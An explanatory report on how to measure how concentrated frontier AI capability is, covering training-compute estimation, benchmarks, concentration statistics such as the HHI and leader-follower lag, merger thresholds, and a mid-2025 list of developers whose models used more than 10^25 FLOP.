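# Measuring and forecasting how concentrated frontier AI capability will be

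## What counts as frontier AI, and who is developing it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2026 these are large language models and the software agents that companies build on them. These programs learn from huge collections of text, code and images, and can then write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Only a few organizations can make them. Concentration, a term from the economics of markets, describes how few they are and how unevenly they share the capability and the resources behind it.

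Measuring concentration is mostly counting, and the hard part is choosing what to count. Counts of models, of the companies that train them and of the owners of the chips will differ on the same day, and all three may be correct.

### Training, inference and the units of computing power

A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and the largest models have trillions of them. During training, a computer sets their values by repeatedly making a prediction on a piece of data, measuring the error, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce it. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Training a large model can take 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion) or more.

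Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI companies bought in 2023 and 2024, is rated at 1,979 trillion operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on AI, and much of the evidence on this subject comes from it. At that speed, one H100 would need about 160 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, and 10,000 would need just under six days. Real training runs take several times longer, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, and because the rating assumes 8-bit numbers. Much training uses 16-bit numbers, which halve the H100's speed.

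Developers seldom publish the training compute of their models, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* describes the usual methods, which calculate compute from the number of parameters and the size of the dataset, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. Where a company discloses none of these, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's test scores. Because estimates made from test scores are derived from capability, they are not independent evidence that more compute brings more capability.

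Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* points out that the training run that produces a named model is only the last step of a longer process. Companies first spend heavily on experiments at various scales, so a newcomer with enough chips for one large run may still be far from able to match the original developer.

Inference is running a finished model, as when ChatGPT replies to a user. According to figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between inference and research (including training) in 2025, while serving around a billion users. So a company's total computing power overstates what it can put into its next model, and a company with many customers needs more of its chips for inference.

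Those chips come in many designs, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). They divide a chip's rated speed by that of the H100 and multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. FLOP measures how much computation has been done, while H100e measures how fast a group of chips could do it. H100e is based on the speed on the specification sheet and doesn't account for memory or the connections between chips, both of which affect how fast a real model runs.

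### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. FrontierCode 2.0, from the AI company Cognition, has 132 programming tasks taken from open-source projects. A model's code change passes if a maintainer of the project would accept it, and an attempt that fails any essential check scores zero. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 46%.

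Each benchmark tests one kind of work, so testers combine several into an index. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, uses nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. A model's score can depend heavily on its settings. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at the highest effort setting, which lets it work longest on each task, and 35 at the lowest.

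The choice of tests matters as much. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported on 23 October that the new model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had scored 55 on the index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53. Four days later Artificial Analysis released version 5 of the index. Neither model had changed, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell to 46 and GPT-6 Astra's rose to 57.

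### Open-weight and closed models

Claude Opus 5.5 is a closed model, which means customers send it requests through Anthropic or a cloud company but never receive its parameters (weights). Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the parameters and run the model on their own machines. Whether a model counts as open-weight can depend on the date, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot began selling access to it through its own service on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis named it the top open-weight model, with a score of 46, while noting that the weights were not yet out. The best score among models that people could download that day was 32. By 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) placed Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier.

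An open release makes access to a model less concentrated, because anyone with suitable hardware can run it and the developer cannot take it back. It does not change the number of organizations able to make such a model.

### Models, developers, owners and countries

Counts of frontier AI differ depending on whether they count models or developers. Anthropic, a San Francisco company, makes the Claude models, which are among the strongest available. Four of them (Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and Fable) appear in the October results of Artificial Analysis, so Anthropic adds at least four to a count of models but one to a count of developers.

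According to Epoch AI, cloud companies own virtually all the computing power that Anthropic and OpenAI use, so a count of chip owners gives each developer roughly zero. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025, then added SpaceX and CoreWeave, a company that specializes in renting out AI chips, in 2026. At the end of 2025, an Amazon campus in Indiana held about 700,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, equal to some 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic was its only or main user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* dataset assigns rented chips to their owner, so it counts the Indiana chips as Amazon's.

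Amazon owns a very large stock of chips and trains its own models, but Epoch AI judges its in-house lab to be well behind those of Google and Meta.

| Unit of the count | Anthropic | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four Claude models in the October 2026 index results | Ergo, an open-weight model 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026 |
| Developers | One of the three strongest | Outside the leading group |
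| Owners of chips | Owns almost none | Among the five largest owners |
| Countries | United States | United States |

Estimating how much computing power each developer uses requires a rule for what counts as use. Amazon's customers, for example, can access Claude through Amazon's service, on Amazon's chips. Epoch AI counts that computing power as Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for it and records all the revenue. It tries to leave out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers, because OpenAI did not pay for those. Choices like this can change a developer's estimated total by 10 to 25%.

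Some rival AI companies also supply one another. Google rents chips to Anthropic, which competes with Google's own lab, and SpaceX rents capacity to both companies.

Assigning chips to countries raises the same difficulty. If an American cloud company builds a data center in Ireland and rents it to a Chinese developer, the chips are American by owner, Irish by location, and Chinese by user. A national share is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states which rule it follows. Epoch AI's datasets follow different rules. *AI Chip Owners* groups Chinese chips by the nationality of the company that bought them and leaves out smuggled ones, while a newer dataset uses customs records to work out where chips ended up.

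### The leading developers in late 2026

A frontier developer is an organization whose best model is at or near the highest capability then available. Which organizations qualify depends on how large a gap counts as "near". On 27 October, the leader scored 58 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. A margin of five points includes two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. A margin of eight also includes Google, whose Gemini 4 Argon scored 50. Moonshot, a Chinese company, is within 12 points, and two more Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, are within 26. On the previous version of the index, four days earlier, at least four developers would have been inside the five-point margin, including Anthropic, Moonshot, OpenAI and Google.

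Eight points is a reasonable cutoff for late 2026 because it separates the three companies with the strongest public models from the rest. They are Anthropic, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models), and Google (whose lab Google DeepMind makes Gemini). Outside testers can score only the models they can run, and a company may have a stronger one that it hasn't released.

Other definitions are broader. Epoch AI's *AI Models* defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released. The top ten always has ten places, so concentration can be measured by counting the developers that hold them, but not by counting frontier models. Epoch AI (2026) defines frontier developers to include both those with the most computing power and those with less that still compete on capability, such as the leading Chinese labs.

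Meta and SpaceXAI belong in the wider circle mainly because of their computing power. By Epoch AI's central estimates, they ranked fourth and fifth among developers at the end of 2025, with roughly 1.0 million and 0.6 million H100e. Neither had a model among the top six on the October index, though Meta's Muse Wonder Full came first on one of the nine tests, which involves working with PDF documents. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX has acquired. SpaceX runs Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world as of November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

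The Chinese members of the group are Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which all built their reputations on open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest model from the four, and ranked first among all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shared the best score among downloadable models in late October, 32. Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, in July (Tunguz, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models from any country trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026.

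Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* refers to six leading Chinese AI firms, though another analyst might reasonably list only three. Epoch AI's dataset of computing power by developer covers five companies, all American, and a reader could easily mistake it for a worldwide list. Epoch AI explains that it began with the companies it knew best.

### An official list, and what counts are for

Official lists are one possible guide to who is developing frontier AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up internal safety controls,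 a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board oversight committee. The accord is voluntary, though *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

The six signatories are not a complete or exact list of frontier developers. They include Nvidia, whose main business is selling chips to the others, but not Moonshot or the other Chinese developers. They are not a full list of chip owners either, since Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. The September reports list xAI, while The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story from December, lists SpaceX instead. Anyone who merges the two lists without knowing that SpaceX acquired xAI will count seven companies.

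Comparing official lists over time is an even worse way to measure concentration. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) recorded that 15 "leading" American AI companies had made voluntary commitments the year before and that Apple had just joined them. The drop from these sixteen companies to the six named in 2026 doesn't show that concentration rose, because the two administrations gathered different groups of companies for different documents.

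Careful counts of frontier developers are useful to policymakers. Lawmakers who attach duties to a level of training compute, as the 2023 US executive order on AI did until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, need to know how many companies the threshold will cover. Officials who restrict chip exports to China want to know how much computing power Chinese developers have despite the restrictions, and how close their models come to the frontier. Negotiators need to know which companies an agreement must include. An agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would cover every developer within eight points of the lead in October 2026, but it would not bind Moonshot, four points further back. An agreement to control chips would need a different set of signatories, starting with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which together owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing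 power at the end of 2025.

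## Ways to express concentration as a number

After deciding what to count, analysts can choose among five statistics. Two count the developers above a threshold of training compute, which is either fixed or tied to the leader's level. Two others are the combined share of the largest few developers and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is also based on shares. The fifth is the lag between leaders and followers, in months. These statistics can move in opposite directions in the same year.

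Suppose the world has four AI developers, A, B, C and D. Each puts all its computing power into training one model at a time, and every run lasts equally long. A's latest model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, B's 0.9 × 10^26, C's 0.6 × 10^26 and D's 0.3 × 10^26. The total is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so their shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent.

### Counts above a threshold

An absolute threshold is a fixed level of training compute, T. The statistic is

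N(T) = the number of developers whose largest run used at least T.

When T is 10^26 FLOP, only A qualifies, so the count is one, but all four qualify when T is 10^25 FLOP. Lawmakers need this count when they base duties on a level of compute.

A relative threshold moves with the leader. The analyst picks a fraction, f, and calculates

N(f) = the number of developers whose largest run used at least f × the largest run by anyone.

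If f is one tenth, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and all four developers meet it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) sets its "frontier-connected" thresholds at three widths, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude below the largest run (factors of about 3, 10 and 32). At the narrowest width, the count falls to three because A's run is four times as large as D's, so a relative count means little unless the width is reported with it.

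The same paper describes how a regulator could use such a threshold by looking up the largest existing model every three months and requiring extra reporting for any new model that exceeded it or came within a factor of ten of it. The paper's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, but only 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. The number of developers behind these models would be smaller.

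Relative counts depend heavily on the size of the leader's run, which outsiders usually have to estimate. If they estimate A's run at 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, four times its true size, the one-tenth threshold rises to 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP and D falls below it, even though D's run has not changed.

### Shares, the HHI and the effective number

A count treats a developer just above the bar and one far above it as equals. Shares keep the difference in size. The simplest share statistic adds up the largest few:

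Combined share of the top k = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ, with the largest share first.

Economists call the combined share of the k largest developers the concentration ratio. In the example, the top two hold 70%. The top four would hold 100% however they divided it, so the ratio is informative only when k is smaller than the number of developers. According to the textbook publisher OpenStax, the ratio was an early tool of competition regulators, who usually applied it to the largest four to eight firms.

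The combined share hides how the top few divide it. Replace the four developers with five, one holding 60% and the others 10% each, and the top two still hold 70%. The HHI separates the two cases, because it squares each share before adding:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

For the original four, that is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. For the five, it is 0.40. The HHI is also the probability that two units of compute picked at random belong to the same developer. Regulators write shares as percentages, which multiplies the result by 10,000, so 0.30 becomes 3,000. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page gives the example of a slightly more even market, with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which has an HHI of 2,600.

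Few people have a feel for what 0.30 means, so analysts often turn it into an effective number:

Effective number = 1 / HHI

The effective number of developers in the four-developer case is 3.3, meaning that capability is as concentrated as it would be among 3.3 equal developers. The five-developer case has an effective number of 2.5, so it is more concentrated despite having more developers.

An analyst who knows only the leader's share can calculate a range for the HHI. If the leader holds 40%, the HHI is lowest (about 0.16) when many tiny developers share the rest, and highest (0.36) when a second developer also holds 40% and a third holds 20%. The effective number is therefore between 2.8 and 6.3. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* uses a simpler version of this reasoning: if the largest run takes half of all training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, but if it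 takes 5%, up to twenty can.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices in the market for running language models, shows the top four firms' combined share and the HHI changing at different rates. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the top four's share fell modestly, from about 95% to 81%. The HHI fell by more than half, from 4,558 to 2,086, mainly because OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. The effective number of equal-sized firms rose from 2.2 to 4.8.

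### The lag

Counts and shares work well for quantities that add up, such as FLOP, chips or sales, but benchmark scores do not add up. Suppose that the four developers' best models score 60, 55, 50 and 45 on some test. Treating those scores as shares of their total gives an HHI of 0.25, as if the four were almost equal. If the testers removed 40 points' worth of questions that every model answers correctly, the scores would be 20, 15, 10 and 5, and the HHI would be 0.30, even though the models had not changed. The HHI of test scores is therefore meaningless.

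The lag avoids this problem by using dates:

Lag at level c = the date the follower first reached c − the date a leader first reached c

If A first scored 45 in June and D did so in December, D's lag at that level is six months. If A scores 60 in December, the capability gap that month is 15 points. Stretching or compressing the test's scale can change the gap but not the lag, as long as the models stay in the same order. However, analysts can calculate the lag only for levels the follower has already reached, so in December they can't yet calculate D's lag at 60.

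### Multiplying everyone's compute by ten

Training runs keep growing, and growth alone can greatly change the absolute count. Suppose all four developers train new models with ten times as much compute, so their runs are now 12, 9, 6 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP. All four are above 10^26 FLOP, so the absolute count rises from one to four. The shares, the HHI, the effective number and the relative count stay the same.

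Now suppose instead that B, C and D multiply their compute by ten while A multiplies its compute by a hundred.

| Statistic | At the start | All four × 10 | A × 100, the others × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers above 10^26 FLOP | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Developers with at least a tenth of the largest run | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Combined share of the top two | 70% | 70% | 93% |
| HHI | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Effective number | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

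In the last column, A is far ahead of everyone else, yet the absolute count has risen from one to four. An absolute count measures how many developers have reached a fixed level of compute, not whether the frontier is becoming more concentrated. Since a developer's largest run to date never shrinks, the count can fall only when a developer closes or merges with another. The number of companies above 10^25 FLOP can therefore grow while the frontier narrows to one company.

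### Choosing the denominator

A share is a fraction of some total, and the choice of total can matter more than the data. The four developers hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the compute they use together. If the world uses twice as much, their world shares are 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent, and the squares of those shares add up to 0.075. The HHI then depends on who holds the other half. If thousands of small users hold it, the HHI stays close to 0.075 and the effective number is about 13. If a single developer missing from the list holds it, the HHI is 0.325 and the effective number is 3.1.

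Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, handles this by keeping unlisted firms in the total but leaving out their squared shares. This assumes they are all tiny, so the published figure is a lower bound on the true HHI. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) calculates an HHI for AI investment in the three leading countries and states that this is not a global figure.

Analysts must also choose which quantity to compute shares of. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) weights organizations by their number of business relationships, and notes that weighting them by revenue would probably show more concentration. Akimitsu measures shares of frontier model releases, defining "frontier" broadly enough to include 164 models in 2025, and shares of model use through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. These measures and the sales figures in *Tiered Super-Moore's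 Law* give very different estimates of concentration.

| What the shares measure | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Business relationships of organizations that work on AI models (*Mapping the AI Supply Chain*) | 0.036 | 27.6 developers and other firms |
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer (Akimitsu) | 0.049 | 20 developers |
| Use through OpenRouter, 20 July 2026 (Akimitsu) | 0.115 | 8.7 providers |
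| Market for running language models, early 2026 (*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*) | 0.209 | 4.8 firms |
| Frontier models released in 2025, by country (calculated from Akimitsu's counts) | about 0.40 | 2.5 countries |

None of the five is a measure of who could train the next leading model. Shares of computing power come closer, though they also have a flaw.

### Equal compute, unequal capability

Compute shares can misstate how concentrated capability is, because Akimitsu describes a trained model as the product of compute, data and algorithms, and developers with the same compute can differ in the other two. If each of the four developers has 25% of the compute, the HHI is 0.25 and the effective number is four. But if A's training methods get four times as much out of each FLOP, its 25 units of compute are equivalent to 100 of a rival's, and A holds 57% of the total after this adjustment. The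 HHI is then 0.39 and the effective number is 2.6. Meta is a real example of the mismatch, since its models rank lower than its computing power does.

Unlike shares of compute, the lag can reveal this. Akimitsu cites an estimate that training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the deep-learning era. In the original example, D has a quarter of A's compute, or two doublings less, so it would trail A by a year if capability depended on compute alone. It trails by only six months, so D must have reached a score of 45 with about half the compute that A needed, perhaps through better algorithms or distillation (training on the outputs of a stronger model).

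### Why merger regulators use the HHI

Albert Hirschman devised the index in 1945 to study countries' foreign trade, and Orris Herfindahl used it in 1950 to study the US steel industry. According to *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index and the Distribution of Social Surplus* (Spiegel, 2021), the index reached regulators through the economist George Stigler, who linked it in 1964 to how easily firms can collude. William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, then brought it into the 1982 US merger guidelines, where it replaced the combined market share of the top four firms.

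The squares have an economic justification. In a standard model of competition, firms sell identical goods and each decides how much to produce. Selling one more unit lowers the price of every unit, and this costs a large firm more than a small one, so large firms hold back output and earn wider margins. Each firm's margin, as a fraction of the price, equals its market share divided by the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%). To average the margins across the industry, an economist weights each firm by its share. The share thus enters twice, once as margin and once as weight, and the average margin is

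Average margin = HHI / elasticity of demand

If the four developers sold identical goods and the elasticity of demand was 2, their margins would be 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent. The average margin, weighted by share, would be 15%, which is the HHI of 0.30 divided by the elasticity. Spiegel shows that the HHI also reflects how the gains from trade are split between firms' owners and their customers. If demand is linear, the ratio of the owners' gain to the customers' gain is twice the HHI, so here the owners would gain 60% as much as the customers.

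The effect of a merger on the HHI is also easy to calculate, since combining firms with shares a and b raises it by 2ab. If C and D merged, the HHI would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points, whatever the shares of the other two firms.

### Why the cut-offs do not carry over

Under the US Department of Justice's current *Guideline 1*, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and US antitrust agencies presume that a merger there is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points. The merging companies can try to rebut the presumption.

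The first half of this test is almost uninformative for frontier developers, because any group of five or fewer is "highly concentrated" whatever their shares. For any number of firms, the HHI is lowest when their shares are equal, and five equal firms already score 2,000. The three developers with the strongest public models in late 2026 could not score below 3,333.

The second half applies only when there is a merger, and usually there isn't one. This matters because the change in the HHI seems to be the informative part. In *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers*, Nocke and Whinston (2022) simulated mergers between brewers in local beer markets and calculated how much each merger would have to cut costs to leave drinkers no worse off. The required cut depended strongly on how much the merger raised the HHI, and hardly at all on the resulting level of the HHI. They also point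 out that the agencies never clearly explained the economic basis of their cut-offs.

US agencies raised the threshold for "highly concentrated" from 1,800 to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* labels its 2026 figure of 2,086 "moderately concentrated", which matches the 2010 threshold but not the current one. According to Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines*, the European Union's older guidelines set their upper threshold at 2,000, so a market at 1,900 was above the 2023 US threshold but below the European one. The European Commission has since replaced those guidelines for mergers notified from 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026).

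Most importantly, the cut-offs are meant to catch mergers that would weaken competition, and they apply to sales in a market whose customers can switch between products, but training compute is not a product with customers. The worry about frontier AI is often something other than weak competition, such as one company gaining a decisive lead, or too many companies for a safety agreement to cover. A high HHI is a good sign if the worry is too many companies.

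*Guideline 1* allows the agencies to count the significant competitors where shares are hard to measure or a wide gap separates the main competitors from the rest. This method suits AI better because both conditions are common in frontier AI, but the guideline gives no cut-off for the count.

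## Counting developers above a training-compute threshold

An analyst can use a training-compute threshold to decide which developers count as significant competitors. The analyst searches for models that might be above the threshold, estimates each one's training compute, decides which are separate models, and groups them by developer. In mid-2025, Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP gave a reason for most of its estimates, so readers could check the work at each step.

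### Searching for candidates

To find models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked at recent releases from the leading labs, the top of the benchmark rankings, and the most-downloaded language models on Hugging Face, a website where developers post open models. It checked every recent release from seven companies that it knew had enough chips (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance) and reviewed other developers more briefly. To catch lesser-known labs, it examined any model that scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring of three models above the threshold (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). For Chinese models it used a lower cutoff, based on the scores of models trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, such as Llama 3 70B.

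Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly under 10^25 FLOP to train. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 beat Movie Gen in viewer preference tests, and both companies had plenty of chips, so Epoch AI added both models to its list.

In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) describe an earlier and wider search for models above 10^23 FLOP. They searched the web in 15 languages besides English, reading the top 100 results for each of three to six keywords, and found many unfamiliar models through the Chinese search engine Baidu. They identified 81 models above that threshold and another 86 that might be, but whose developers had published too little to tell.

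Any such search will miss some models. Rahman and colleagues point out that a company's chatbot may run on its own model or on one rented from OpenAI, and that customers often can't tell which. Labs may also train large models and never announce them. Searching by test score also misses large models with mediocre scores, so an obscure developer of such a model will stay off the list unless it publishes the model's size.

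### Estimating compute from chips or from data

If the developer has disclosed its hardware, the estimate is a multiplication:

Training compute = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak speed of one chip × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' rated speed that a training run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts it at 30 to 50% for large runs. OpenAI disclosed that ImageGPT, an early image model, took roughly 2,500 days of computing on one Nvidia V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization and 16-bit numbers, for which a V100 is rated at 125 trillion operations a second. This gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50% utilization, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP, two thirds higher.

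Sometimes the only evidence of a model's training compute is what it cost to train. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI combined the known training cost with a cloud provider's chip rental prices. Such estimates can be very imprecise. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, based on comments from Anthropic suggesting that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

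The other direct method needs no hardware details:

Training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The number of operations (FLOP) needed to train a model is about six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens in its training data, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model processes the token, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. If the developer passes the data through the model more than once, the total is multiplied by the number of passes. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. *Compute-intensive models*, an Epoch AI table, multiplies these two numbers by six to get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure that Meta published.

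Developers now often build models from many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. For these models, the formula must use the number of active parameters, but outsiders often know only the total. For example, training a hypothetical model with 2.4 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP if every parameter were active. If one in eight were active, it would take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the 10^26 threshold.

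Epoch AI prefers counting operations where it can, because the hardware method usually involves guessing the utilization. When a developer discloses enough for both methods, the two estimates can agree closely. For Llama 2 70B, Epoch AI multiplied 1.72 million chip-hours by the chip's speed and 40% utilization and got 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting operations gave 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 9% higher.

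Epoch AI labels its training-compute estimates by how far off they may be. There is a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one, and a factor of about 31 of a "speculative" one. A speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP therefore has a range of roughly 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, too wide to show whether the model is above or below a legal threshold within it.

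### Estimating compute from test scores

When a developer discloses neither the chips nor the data used to train a model, Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knows, and finds the compute at which the curve matches the model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks.

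Training methods improve, so a recent model needs less compute to reach a given score than an older one did. To limit the error this causes, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

It tested the method by hiding the true compute of several models and estimating it from their scores. On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model trained with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP but estimated at 4.6 × 10^24. The method overestimates the compute of unusually efficient developers because their models score higher than the curves predict for the compute used.

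Errors near the threshold matter most when counting the developers above it. Two of the test models used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, but the method put both above it. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen2.5 72B, which used 7.9 × 10^24, and 2.0 × 10^25 for Llama 3 70B, which used 6.3 × 10^24. Two cases are weak evidence, but they are a reason for caution about any developer that is on the list only because of one benchmark-based estimate slightly above the threshold. Of the 25 models on the list with figures from Epoch AI, whether benchmark-based or not, 12 are within a factor of 2.2 of the threshold.

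### Separate models and separate developers

Epoch AI does not count a new release separately if the developer built it on a model already on the list, so the many variants of Llama 3.1 405B count once. The rule is hard to apply to closed models. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each have an entry, as do o1 and o3, although Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built those two on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. A stricter count could be well below 33 models, but the number of developers would be the same, because all of these models belong to OpenAI.

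In Epoch AI's full database, a model's recorded compute includes that of any earlier model it builds on. A small company that fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B can therefore appear with more than 10^25 FLOP, nearly all of which Meta used. The database has a field for the base model, filled in for 709 of its 3,731 entries, and analysts should remove any entry whose base model came from another developer.

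Epoch AI treats Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind as different organizations, so a count by name can include one company three times. xAI's models now belong to SpaceXAI. A model with several developers counts toward each one's total.

### The list of mid-2025

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers. The table gives each developer's largest training run that has an estimate.

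| Developer | Models listed | Largest run with an estimate | FLOP | Epoch AI's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2 | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision |
| Anthropic | 5 | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| OpenAI | 8 | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Meta | 2 | Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25 | High-precision |
| Google | 6 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
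| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 2 | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| ByteDance | 1 | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | High-precision |
| Mistral | 2 | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Nvidia | 1 | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | High-precision |
| Aramco | 1 | Metabrain | 1.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Huawei | 1 | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | High-precision |
| Inflection | 2 | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | High-precision |

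The count of twelve developers above 10^25 FLOP is uncertain because three of them are within 10% of the threshold, and because Epoch AI names 22 models that it believes used less than 10^25 FLOP but cannot rule out having used more. The twelve include Aramco (the Saudi oil company) and Inflection but not DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba, which are three of the four Chinese developers near the frontier in late 2026.

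Two developers, xAI and Anthropic, are above 10^26 FLOP, but only xAI clearly exceeds it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a range inferred largely from the probable size of smaller Claude models. OpenAI might also be above the threshold. Epoch AI's explanation of its Opus 4 estimate groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 as "next-generation" models, but its training-compute figure for GPT-4.5 is a seventh of its figure for Grok-3.

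Eight models have no compute estimate. OpenAI made four of them (GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and Sora) and Google made the other four (Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2 and Veo 3). Epoch AI included them because they performed well and their developers had enough chips to train them. The missing estimates don't affect the total of 12 developers, since both companies qualify through other models, but they do affect the count at the higher threshold. Google's largest estimate is for a model from 2023, and nobody outside the company knows how much bigger its later models were. The count of two developers above 10^26 FLOP could therefore be too high or too low.

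If the threshold is one tenth of the largest training run, it is 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and five developers exceed it: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Meta qualifies only because of Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Epoch AI made the estimate. Meta's largest finished model used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The Grok-3 estimate affects the count most because it sets the threshold. If Grok-3 used half as much compute as estimated, Zhipu and ByteDance would also qualify, bringing the count to seven. If it used twice as much, only xAI and Anthropic would qualify.

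### Estimates for 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its data still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. According to the same summary, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached roughly 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. Either the largest runs have fallen behind this trend or outsiders can no longer identify them.

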